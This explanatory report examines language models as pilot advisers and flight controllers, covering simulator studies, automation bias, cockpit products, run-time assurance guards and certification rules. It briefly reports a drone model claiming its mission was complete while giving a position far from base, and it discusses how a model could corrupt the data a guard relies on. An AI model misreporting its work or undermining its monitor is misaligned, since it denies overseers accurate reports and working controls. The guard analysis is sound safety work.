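In 2025, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues tested this with 23 volunteer pilots in *A Pilot Study*. Each flew a simulated single-engine Beech G36 from Telluride in the Colorado mountains. The researchers modelled two scenarios on real accidents, set the temperature to 39°C and loaded the aircraft to its maximum weight. At that temperature and altitude, an aircraft performs as it normally would at 14,065 feet, where the air is about 35 percent thinner than at sea level. By the lift formula, the wings need about 24 percent more speed than at sea level to carry the same weight.

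In the first scenario, the engine was failing. The only sign was that it ran at 2,500 revolutions per minute during take-off instead of at least 2,650. Pilots passed only if they abandoned the take-off. In the second, the engine was sound, but the wind favoured a runway that led into a canyon with no way out. The flaps also had to be up, which pilots could learn only from a 419-page handbook. Pilots had two attempts to climb to 14,500 feet, high enough to clear the mountains.

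The researchers randomly assigned the pilots to one of two assistants. One, LISA, compares live flight data, such as speed, position and engine readings, with reports of past accidents and near-accidents. It then issues short written and spoken alerts without being asked. For example, it warned pilots about the dangerous runway, reminded them to set the flaps and gave them a speed for the climb. The control group could talk or type to Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model that could search the aircraft's manuals, flying videos and runway information.

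| Scenario | Survived with LISA | Survived with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Failing engine | 80% | 0% |
| Thin air and mountains | 100% | 36% |

Every pilot in the control group took off with the failing engine, stalled and hit the ground. Only four of the eleven completed the second scenario. The LISA percentages would fit a group of ten, since the results exclude pilots who refused to fly. If that group had ten pilots, a gap as large as the one in the first scenario would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

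### How the model's advice led to two crashes

Nine of the eleven control pilots lost trust in Claude during the first scenario and did not use it in the second. Claude gave the other two wrong advice about the flaps, and both lost control and crashed. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended, and Claude applied this rule to the G36. In the thin air, extended flaps reduced the aircraft's already poor ability to climb. When an aircraft climbs poorly, pilots tend to pull back on the yoke, which can cause a stall.

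This is the same kind of error as closing the Piper's cowl flap during an engine fire, but this time the model could search the right handbook. Arnold and colleagues do not report whether the search found the relevant page, so the error could have come from the search or from the model's use of the result.

Most of the pilots had made the same wrong assumption about the flaps, so the model's answer removed any doubts they had. A misconception common among pilots is likely to be common in the model's training text too. Human checkers are least likely to catch these shared errors, just as copies of one model are poor backups for each other because they tend to make the same mistakes.

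The evidence against Claude is the content of its answers and their known effect on the aircraft. The crash counts alone do not show that its advice made matters worse. Both pilots who used Claude crashed, but so did five of the nine who ignored it. If the advice had had no effect, there would still have been a 38 percent chance that both users were among the seven pilots who crashed.

### Content, length, timing and workload

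The experiment shows that LISA as a whole worked much better than this chat system, but it cannot show which feature made the difference. It also cannot show whether Claude was worse than no assistant, because no group flew without one.

Timing probably mattered most in the first scenario. Claude responded only to questions, and a pilot who had not noticed the low engine speed had no reason to ask about it. But LISA also had live engine readings, while Claude's instructions named only the aircraft and the airports. Because LISA had both an earlier warning and better data, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

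The wrong flap advice clearly played a part in the second scenario, but how much it mattered is unknown because no pilots used the same chat system with correct advice. Many pilots also complained about Claude's long answers. That may explain why they stopped using it, but nobody tested a version with short answers.

Workload cannot explain the gap by itself, because both groups flew alone without an autopilot. But it may have made the other problems worse, since a long answer is harder to follow while flying close to the ground. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) presents a language model system that adjusts its guidance to the pilot's mental workload. Eight pilots tried it in virtual reality, with some early signs of success, but they were preparing for a flight, not handling an emergency.

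LISA also had an advantage because the scenarios recreated the kind of accident it draws on. A failure without a close precedent would be a harder test.

A better experiment would give four groups of pilots the same model with the same live data, varying only whether its messages are short or long and whether it sends them unprompted or only in answer to a question. A fifth group would fly without an assistant. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between survival rates of 50 and 80 percent, researchers would need about 39 pilots per group, or nearly 200 in total.

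### A model that receives the aircraft's warnings

Schlichting and colleagues connected a system called LeRAAT to the X-Plane simulator. Unlike the control group's assistant, it has live flight data and responds automatically when the aircraft issues a serious warning. GPT-4o then receives the warning messages, a list of nearby runways and the ten most relevant passages from the aircraft's documents, and writes a short recommendation. The pilot can ask follow-up questions.

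Three professional pilots tried the model in a simulated Airbus A320neo. In one scenario, the fuel in the two wings became unbalanced on a flight from Miami to San Francisco. The model identified a possible leak and ranked airports where the aircraft could land. In the other, two hydraulic pumps failed during an approach to Seattle in bad weather, and the model advised the crew to land because more systems might fail if they waited.

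All three pilots valued the suggestions about where to land. Those who followed the model's advice resolved the situation faster, but three pilots are too few to show that the advice was the reason. The test had no control group and did not measure how often the advice was correct. The pilots also wanted to speak to the system instead of typing, and noticed that it lacked official notices about hazards and closures.

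Automatic activation helps only if the aircraft detects the fault. In the first Telluride scenario, LeRAAT would not have activated unless the low engine speed had triggered an alarm. Schlichting and colleagues also list the pilot's final authority as a safeguard against wrong advice, but that safeguard depends on pilots noticing the errors.

### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, even when other information contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has two forms in aviation: people overlook problems that an automatic system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice.

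*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that measured the second form in medicine. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and the other half could consult the same recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted in three cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of each group chose to consult the recommendations.

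Physicians with unaltered advice named the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for those whose advice contained errors in half the cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other half, the second group's accuracy was about 62 percent in the cases with flawed advice.

The trial had no group without a model, so some of that drop may have come from not getting good advice rather than from getting bad advice. The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case and could consult other sources. A pilot close to the ground has far less time, so the tendency could be stronger in a cockpit, although the trial did not test this.

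An earlier aviation experiment did include a group without AI support. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested how 32 professional pilots chose alternative airports with four versions of a decision aid that was not a language model. In one scenario, the aid recommended Hanover but had no information about the heavy traffic there. Six of the eight pilots who received only recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight who received a plain table of airports.

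The recommendations seem to have changed where the pilots began. Most started with the suggested airports, while the two in this group who considered traffic had ignored the suggestions and worked out their own options. Another version of the aid gave no recommendations but marked possible problems in red and let pilots plan ahead during normal flight. Four of eight pilots still chose Hanover without considering traffic, so removing the recommendations may not be enough. Some pilots found the red marks hard to ignore even for slightly wet runways, which they considered harmless.

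People also reject correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public and cadets at the US Military Academy both rejected an AI system's correct advice more often than they followed its wrong advice. The public followed wrong advice in 9 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. One new pilot in the LISA group deliberately ignored LISA's alerts, then blamed it for failing to prevent the accidents.

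The task is therefore to help pilots tell good advice from bad, rather than to raise or lower their trust in general. Ternus (2026), in *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance*, found that a more transparent display helped pilots judge whether their trust was justified, though it did not necessarily increase that trust.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a more direct method with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations, half of which contained errors. But in a cockpit, the light could turn green for the wrong flap setting if all three models had learned the same rule from training aircraft.

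### What cockpit assistants do today

Most assistants now available or in development perform narrower tasks than advising a pilot in an emergency, and many do not appear to use a general-purpose language model. AIN's *Archer, Jeppesen ForeFlight To Bring ATC Transcription to Mobile Devices* (2026) describes Zee, a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of air traffic control radio. Zee will transcribe controllers' instructions in ForeFlight, a flight planning and chart app, so that pilots can check them without relying on memory. In November 2026, ForeFlight's developer was still measuring how well the model worked on real recordings.

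The same company also sells AI agents, but these are for airline operations staff. *Jeppesen Brings AI Agents to ForeFlight* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the first three help crews trade trips, plan rosters and recommend responses to disruptions. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) lists other products for light aircraft. PlaneDNA analyses maintenance records, Daedalean's PilotEye uses vision to detect collision hazards, and Merlin Pilot is meant to act as a virtual safety pilot.

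More ambitious assistants are still in testing. EconoTimes' *Beacon AI Says Murdock Logged 20 Hours on U.S. Air Force Tankers* (2026) reports five test flights of a pilot assistant on three military aircraft. The flight hours show that the system can run on board, but they don't measure how often its advice is right. SyberPilot is an assistant for jets with a single pilot. Ryan (2026) reports in *SyberJet Unveils AI-Assisted Cockpit System* that flight tests of the cockpit system are planned to start in 2027 and the first aircraft deliveries in 2032, but does not say whether the system uses a language model.

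European researchers have tested similar systems with professional pilots. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes AIR-DA, which follows radio instructions during taxiing, supports decisions in cruise and helps prepare for landing. In autumn 2025, 21 commercial pilots flew three simulated situations with and without it, but CORDIS gives no results yet. Another assistant has already flown in a real light aircraft, with four test pilots and simulated emergencies, according to the German Aerospace Center's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted*.

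No product on sale appears to use a general-purpose language model to advise pilots during an emergency. But pilots with a tablet and an internet connection can already ask a chatbot, as the control group at Telluride did.

### The case for an adviser

The strongest practical argument for an adviser is that it gives pilots quick access to information. In the experiment by Zhang et al., 30 of 32 pilots said the main benefit was having everything they needed in one place. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the AI versions chose an airport 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those with the plain table. In a medical emergency, where the nearest airport was usually the obvious choice, pilots were not clearly faster with any of the AI versions than with the table.

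A language model lets a pilot ask questions in ordinary words. With LeRAAT, for example, a pilot can ask how long the fuel will last without remembering which page or display holds the answer. This should help most when a pilot flies alone and nobody else can search a manual. Schlichting and colleagues expect the greatest benefit in general aviation, where pilots usually have less training than airline crews. But a lone pilot also has the least time to check an answer, and is therefore among the most exposed to the model's mistakes.

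An adviser can improve results on average even if it sometimes misleads people. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 physicians conduct 260 difficult consultations by voice with simulated patients. The physicians could give up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one 74.6 percent of the time with an assistant based on GPT-4o, compared with 62.3 percent without it. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7 percent longer. The physicians without the assistant could not look anything up, so the benefit over normal practice is probably smaller.

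When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched it 55.8 percent of the time. Without seeing the suggestion, physicians made the same mistake 38.8 percent of the time, and the difference could be due to chance. As with the flaps, people would have made many of these mistakes without the model.

How accurate an adviser must be depends on how well people do alone. Suppose pilots decide correctly 90 percent of the time after good advice and 62 percent after bad advice, roughly as the physicians in Pakistan did. If the advice is right with probability r, they decide correctly with probability

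0.90r + 0.62(1 − r)

Pilots who are right 80 percent of the time without an adviser would benefit from one if r were above 0.64. For pilots who are right 85 percent of the time, r would have to be above 0.82. These thresholds assume that all mistakes are equally serious, so an adviser could meet them and still cause more deaths if its errors happened mainly during take-offs and landings.

Showing the source can make an answer easier to check. If the assistant at Telluride had displayed the handbook's flap setting, a pilot could have compared it with the model's advice before take-off.

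## Guards around the model and the rules for certification

A pilot can guard against a model's mistakes by checking its answers against the handbook. If the model controls the aircraft itself, software can do part of that job. In run-time assurance, a separate, simpler system checks an untrusted controller's commands during the flight and takes over when the aircraft is about to cross a safety limit. This guard only has to detect a few dangers and get the aircraft out of them, which it can do without information about the destination.

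Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea of a guard to a 1998 proposal for control systems, in which a simple, dependable controller protects a more capable but less dependable one. The approach is attractive for language models because nobody can test them thoroughly enough to show that they meet aviation's failure-rate targets, while a guard can be short enough for engineers to analyse completely.

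### How the guard takes control

The standards organisation ASTM International sets out the method in a document known as F3269. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) divides the system into

- an untrusted controller, which normally flies the aircraft and could be a language model or a program it wrote
- a monitor, which continuously checks the controller's commands, the aircraft's behaviour, or both
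- a trusted backup, which can keep the aircraft safe but may do little else
- a switch, which passes on the commands of either the controller or the backup, as the monitor directs

A further component checks the sensor data before the monitor and the backup use them.

The monitor uses two sets of limits. The aircraft is no longer safe beyond the outer limits, and crossing one counts as a failure of the whole system. The inner limits are closer to normal flight, and the monitor switches to the backup when the aircraft crosses one. If the backup brings the aircraft back inside the inner limits, the monitor may return control to the untrusted controller.

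The US Air Force already has such a guard on its F-16 fighters. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes over, steers it away and returns control to the pilot. In ASTM's account of this kind of system, the untrusted controller is the human pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious.

### A minimum height and a bank limit

Suppose a light aircraft must stay at least 1,000 feet above the ground, and the model commands a descent. The guard needs a time T to detect the problem, switch to the backup and move the elevator. Meanwhile the aircraft keeps sinking at speed v. The backup then pulls up with an upward acceleration a. The total height lost is

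vT + v² / 2a

Suppose T is half a second and the wings produce lift equal to 1.3 times the aircraft's weight, which gives an upward acceleration of 9.7 feet per second squared.

| Rate of descent | Height lost | Monitor must act at |
|---|---|---|
| 500 feet per minute | 8 feet | 1,008 feet |
| 1,500 feet per minute | 45 feet | 1,045 feet |
| 3,000 feet per minute | 154 feet | 1,154 feet |

A monitor that intervened only at 1,000 feet would always act too late. The right moment to intervene depends on the rate of descent, so a fixed inner limit would either fail in a steep descent or interrupt many harmless shallow ones. A real system needs extra margin for sensor errors and gusts.

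A bank limit works the same way. If the limit is 45 degrees and the aircraft is rolling at 20 degrees per second, it rolls another 10 degrees during the half-second delay. If the backup can slow the roll by 40 degrees per second every second, the aircraft rolls 5 more degrees before it stops. The monitor therefore has to act by 30 degrees. At a roll rate of 5 degrees per second, it could wait until about 42 degrees.

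The two limits also affect each other. At 45 degrees of bank, lift of 1.3 times the weight has a vertical component of only 0.92 times the weight, so pulling up would not stop the descent. The backup has to level the wings first, which takes more than two seconds at 20 degrees per second. Descending at 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft loses about 56 more feet in that time, so the monitor has to act at about 1,100 feet instead of 1,045.

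Pulling up also raises the stall speed, by 14 percent in this example. If the model has let the aircraft slow too much, the backup cannot pull up without stalling. The guard must therefore also enforce a minimum speed, even if its only purpose is to keep the aircraft from flying too low.

ASTM requires designers to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. The language model's latency matters less here, because the monitor does not wait for the model's output. If the model sends nothing for 20 seconds, as happened with the simulated Cessna, the monitor can treat this as a fault and switch to the backup.

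A human pilot can serve as the backup, but needs more height to recover. In a descent of 1,500 feet per minute, a pilot who takes five seconds to notice the alarm and pull up would lose 157 feet, compared with 45 for the automatic system. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a proposed machine-learning autopilot with both automatic and human backups. A trusted controller takes over if the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, and the pilot can disconnect the autopilot or take the yoke.

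### Landings, repeated alarms and false readings

A guard that never allowed the aircraft below 1,000 feet would prevent it from landing. ASTM permits limits that change during the flight, so the minimum height could slope down to the runway along the approach path. The guard would then need data identifying the runway the aircraft is approaching, and it could still accept a perfectly flown approach to the wrong airport.

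After a recovery, the model may repeat the command that caused the problem. The guard would then pull the aircraft up, return control to the model and pull the aircraft up again. ASTM advises designers to prevent such rapid switching. One way is to return control only well above the limit, say at 1,300 feet, and only after the model has issued a safe command. Alternatively, the backup could keep control until the pilot decides otherwise.

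The guard must also have reliable data of its own. In the drone tests, one model reported its mission complete while giving a position more than a kilometre from the launch point, so a monitor that relied on the model's reports would be little use. A model that runs the checklists could also corrupt the guard's data less obviously. A conventional altimeter calculates height from air pressure, using a reference pressure that the crew sets for the local weather. If the model sets this reference one inch of mercury too high, the altimeter reads about 1,000 feet too high, and a guard that uses the reading could let the aircraft fly into the ground. Checking the altimeter against satellite positions or a radar measurement of the distance to the ground would reveal the error.

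### A wrong engine shutdown inside every limit

Suppose the left engine of a twin-engine aircraft fails at 5,000 feet above the ground, and the model shuts down the working right engine. The height, bank and speed are still normal, so a monitor that checks only these does not intervene yet. Without thrust, the aircraft might descend at 1,000 feet per minute, and the monitor would switch to the backup about four minutes later, slightly above 1,000 feet. The backup also depends on a working engine, so it could stop the descent only briefly, by giving up speed.

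ASTM's standard addresses this through coverage, the set of situations in which a monitor can detect the problem and a backup can keep the aircraft safe. Designers have to work out this coverage and restrict the aircraft to those situations. In the engine example, the monitor detects the problem too late, and the backup works only if there is thrust.

A rule against cutting the fuel to the only engine still producing power would prevent this accident, but cutting the fuel may be right if that engine is on fire. The guard would then have to check whether the fire warning is genuine and whether the other engine can restart. Each exception makes the guard do more of the diagnosis the model was supposed to do, and makes the guard harder to analyse. The cockpit test by Yuan, Wu and colleagues has 259 safety rules for just 73 emergency tasks in two light aircraft.

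Even a guard with perfect rules would not ensure that a model finishes an emergency procedure. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in that test were unfinished procedures. If a guard had blocked every forbidden action and the model had then finished all the procedures in which it broke a rule, its success rate would have risen only from 72.6 to 75.3 percent. A guard can stop a model from reconnecting the battery during a fire, but it would have to run the checklist itself to make sure that somebody switches the battery off.

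Some errors carried over from driving would also stay within the guard's limits. If the model centres the yoke when it reaches its target heading, an aircraft banked at 30 degrees keeps turning, and a guard with a 45-degree bank limit does not intervene. A guard with a terrain map might intervene before the aircraft hit a hillside, but it would not correct the habit, so the model could make the same mistake on the next turn.

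Other mistakes are easy to catch once someone has thought of them. A limit based on remaining range, for example, would have sent the wildfire drone home in time.

### Why aviation's software rules do not fit a trained network

The guard itself can go through the usual approval process for aircraft software. Under the main standard, DO-178C, developers start from written requirements, such as "sound a warning below 1,000 feet if the landing gear is up". They write code for each requirement and test it. A reviewer can trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and any line of code back to its requirement. Developers have to explain or remove any line that has no requirement.

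A language model has no lines of code about landing gear for a reviewer to check. Its code mostly multiplies and adds learned numbers, and it would be much the same if the model had learned to write poetry. What the model does about landing gear depends on billions of these numbers, and no engineer chose any of them for that purpose. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting from the aviation standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE, identifies this as the gap in current certification. According to the slides, people cannot directly understand the design of a learned model or trace its details to what the system is supposed to do.

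The usual measure of thorough testing also loses its meaning for neural networks. Developers of critical software have to show that their tests have run every part of the code. In conventional software, an unusual emergency often has its own branch, so developers have to test it to meet this requirement. A typical neural network performs nearly the same calculations for every input, so one question about the weather could run almost all of its code without testing how it handles an engine fire.

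SAE International and EUROCAE examined the certification of AI in 2021. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reports that they found existing standards inadequate for certifying safety-critical systems with AI and concluded that the industry would need new ways to show compliance.

EASA proposes to examine the data and the training as well as the code. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the agency's latest draft guidance, explains that developers would show that the training data are correct, complete and representative, and that the system also works on cases it has not seen. They would also declare the conditions in which the system may operate, and evidence that it works in those conditions would partly replace the link from requirement to code.

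This suits a network that finds runways in camera pictures, because developers can collect pictures of runways in different weather and state where the network may be used. It is much harder for a general-purpose language model. An aircraft manufacturer that buys one usually doesn't know what text the model learned from and can't describe every sentence a pilot might type. A harness that lets the model choose only among a few commands would make the outputs easier to describe, but the manufacturer would still know little about the training data.

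### Where the new rules stand in December 2026

No aviation authority appears to have a finished method for certifying a language model that controls an aircraft. The main documents differ in status and in the kinds of AI they cover.

| Document | Status | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed rules on AI trustworthiness | Proposed in November 2025 | To be added later |
| EASA's concept paper, third issue | Draft from June 2026, not binding | Included, with strict limits |
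| FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance | Published in 2024, not a set of rules | No certification method |
| SAE and EUROCAE's joint standard | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | No specific method |

EASA proposed detailed specifications on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA wants them to support AI in the areas of aviation that the Act names and, later, in others. The first version covers supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in examples without known answers. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that generative AI, which includes language models, is to follow.

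A second proposal is meant to apply this general framework to each area of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the proposal was planned for 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA was still working on it in September 2026.

EASA's concept paper covers more than the proposed rules. EASA (2026) accepted comments on the paper's third issue until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, it also allows ready-made language models, but strictly limits how critical their task may be and requires a careful evaluation of their performance. It excludes artificial general intelligence, which EASA considers impossible to certify at present.

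The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. It recommends starting with lower-risk applications. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods, so a manufacturer can't certify a language model by following it. Daleo reports in *Bedford* (2026) that the FAA is also exploring whether AI can help it certify new kinds of aircraft.

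The joint standard by SAE International and EUROCAE is close to publication but narrow. In August 2025, after a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, the two organizations expected to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

According to the 2025 slides, the first issue will cover only systems that are trained with supervised learning and do not keep learning in service. A language model with fixed weights would meet the second condition. However, developers usually also train current models with reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE does not expect its analysis of that method until June 2027.

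The standard also excludes functions above development assurance level C, which corresponds to "major" failures. The two higher levels cover hazardous and catastrophic failures. A language model with unchecked control of the flight path would need the highest level, so it would fall outside the standard even if it met the conditions on training.

EASA is more permissive about models that help engineers before the flight. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. A model could therefore draft an autopilot program, and engineers could put it through the conventional process. They would have to examine it as strictly as one written by a person, which would reduce the time saved.

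### Aircraft that already land themselves

Automatic systems can already land some aircraft without a language model. The FAA first approved Garmin's Autoland in 2020. It takes over from an incapacitated pilot when a passenger presses a button or when it detects that the pilot is not responding. It chooses a suitable airport, broadcasts the plan by radio, lands and stops the aircraft. Its first complete use in a real emergency was in December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure.

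Reliable Robotics has automated more of the flight. Daleo's *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (2026) reports that the company's modified Cessna Caravan taxied, took off and landed autonomously at Albuquerque in October. The flights are part of a three-year federal programme that collects data for future certification standards and could allow some commercial services, such as regional air cargo, before the system is certified.

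These systems are much better evidence than GPT-6 Astra's two successful flights in a video game that software can fly an aeroplane. They also show that landing does not require a general-purpose model. Autoland has a fixed task, and engineers can decide in advance how it should compare runway length, weather and distance. A language model would be more useful for information that nobody planned for, such as a message that the chosen runway is blocked by an overturned lorry.

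An automatic landing system could also be the trusted backup for a language model. Unlike a backup that only levels the wings, it can end the flight safely without someone having to decide what to do next. It would still need a suitable runway within reach and an aircraft that works well enough to get there, and it might not have these if the model has shut down the wrong engine.

### Language models in industrial plants

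Computers control pumps, valves and furnaces in industrial plants. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The document advises that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. It also recommends human oversight and ways for the plant to fail safely.

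This advice does not rule out using a model behind a guard. Suppose a model sets the temperature of a chemical reactor and a separate device cuts off the heating at 200 degrees. The device makes the safety decision, and the model only chooses a temperature below the limit. If the model also decides whether an alarm is false, it is making a safety decision too, and the device may not protect against the consequences.

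Guards are often easier to build for a plant than for an aircraft, because operators can shut down many plant processes and leave them in a safe state, while an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. If the agencies do not trust language models with safety decisions in a plant that can be shut down, there is even less reason to trust them with those decisions in an aircraft.

### How far a guard can make up for an imperfect model

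Supporters of run-time assurance argue that it lets authorities approve useful systems that they would otherwise reject. Nagarajan and colleagues expect it to improve safety in private flying, where better automation could help pilots but conventional certification is expensive. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) makes the stronger claim that the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture keeps this from affecting safety.

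Language models also change often, and a certified guard would not have to change with them. ASTM intends its standard to let developers upgrade the untrusted part with little new certification work. The height calculation above holds for any model, as long as the aircraft and the guard stay the same. But a new model may make more mistakes that the guard doesn't cover, so developers would still have to test it.

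Others doubt that putting guards around an opaque system is enough. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as saying that systems are unsuitable for such uses if nobody can understand or track their decisions. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person also needs training, suitable alerts and a workable way to take over.

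ASTM itself advises designers not to use a guard to excuse a poor controller. A simple calculation shows why. Let λ be the number of dangerous errors the model makes per hour, c the share of them that the guard covers, and q the probability that the guard or its backup fails when needed. The rate of dangerous errors that get through is

λ × [(1 − c) + cq]

Suppose the model makes one dangerous error per 100 hours, and the guard misses one in 100,000 of the errors it is built to detect. If it is built to detect every kind of error, one gets through every 10 million hours. If the kinds it can detect account for only 99 percent of errors, one gets through about every 10,000 hours, a thousand times as often. Making the guard more reliable would then barely help, because nearly all the remaining errors are of kinds it wasn't built to detect.

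Nobody has measured c for a language model in a cockpit. Developers could estimate it by running the model through simulated emergencies with the guard on and counting the dangerous errors that still get through. The emergencies would need to be realistic and varied, because almost any guard would seem to catch every dangerous error if it were tested mostly on steep descents.

A guarded model may still be safer than the alternative. Regulators conventionally certify a system based on what happens when it fails, and give no credit for the accidents it prevents. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's draft would allow a system with a proven overall safety benefit to meet a standard one level lower, except for the most catastrophic failures. Those failures matter most for a model that flies the aircraft, so its developers would still need a guard that meets the full standard.
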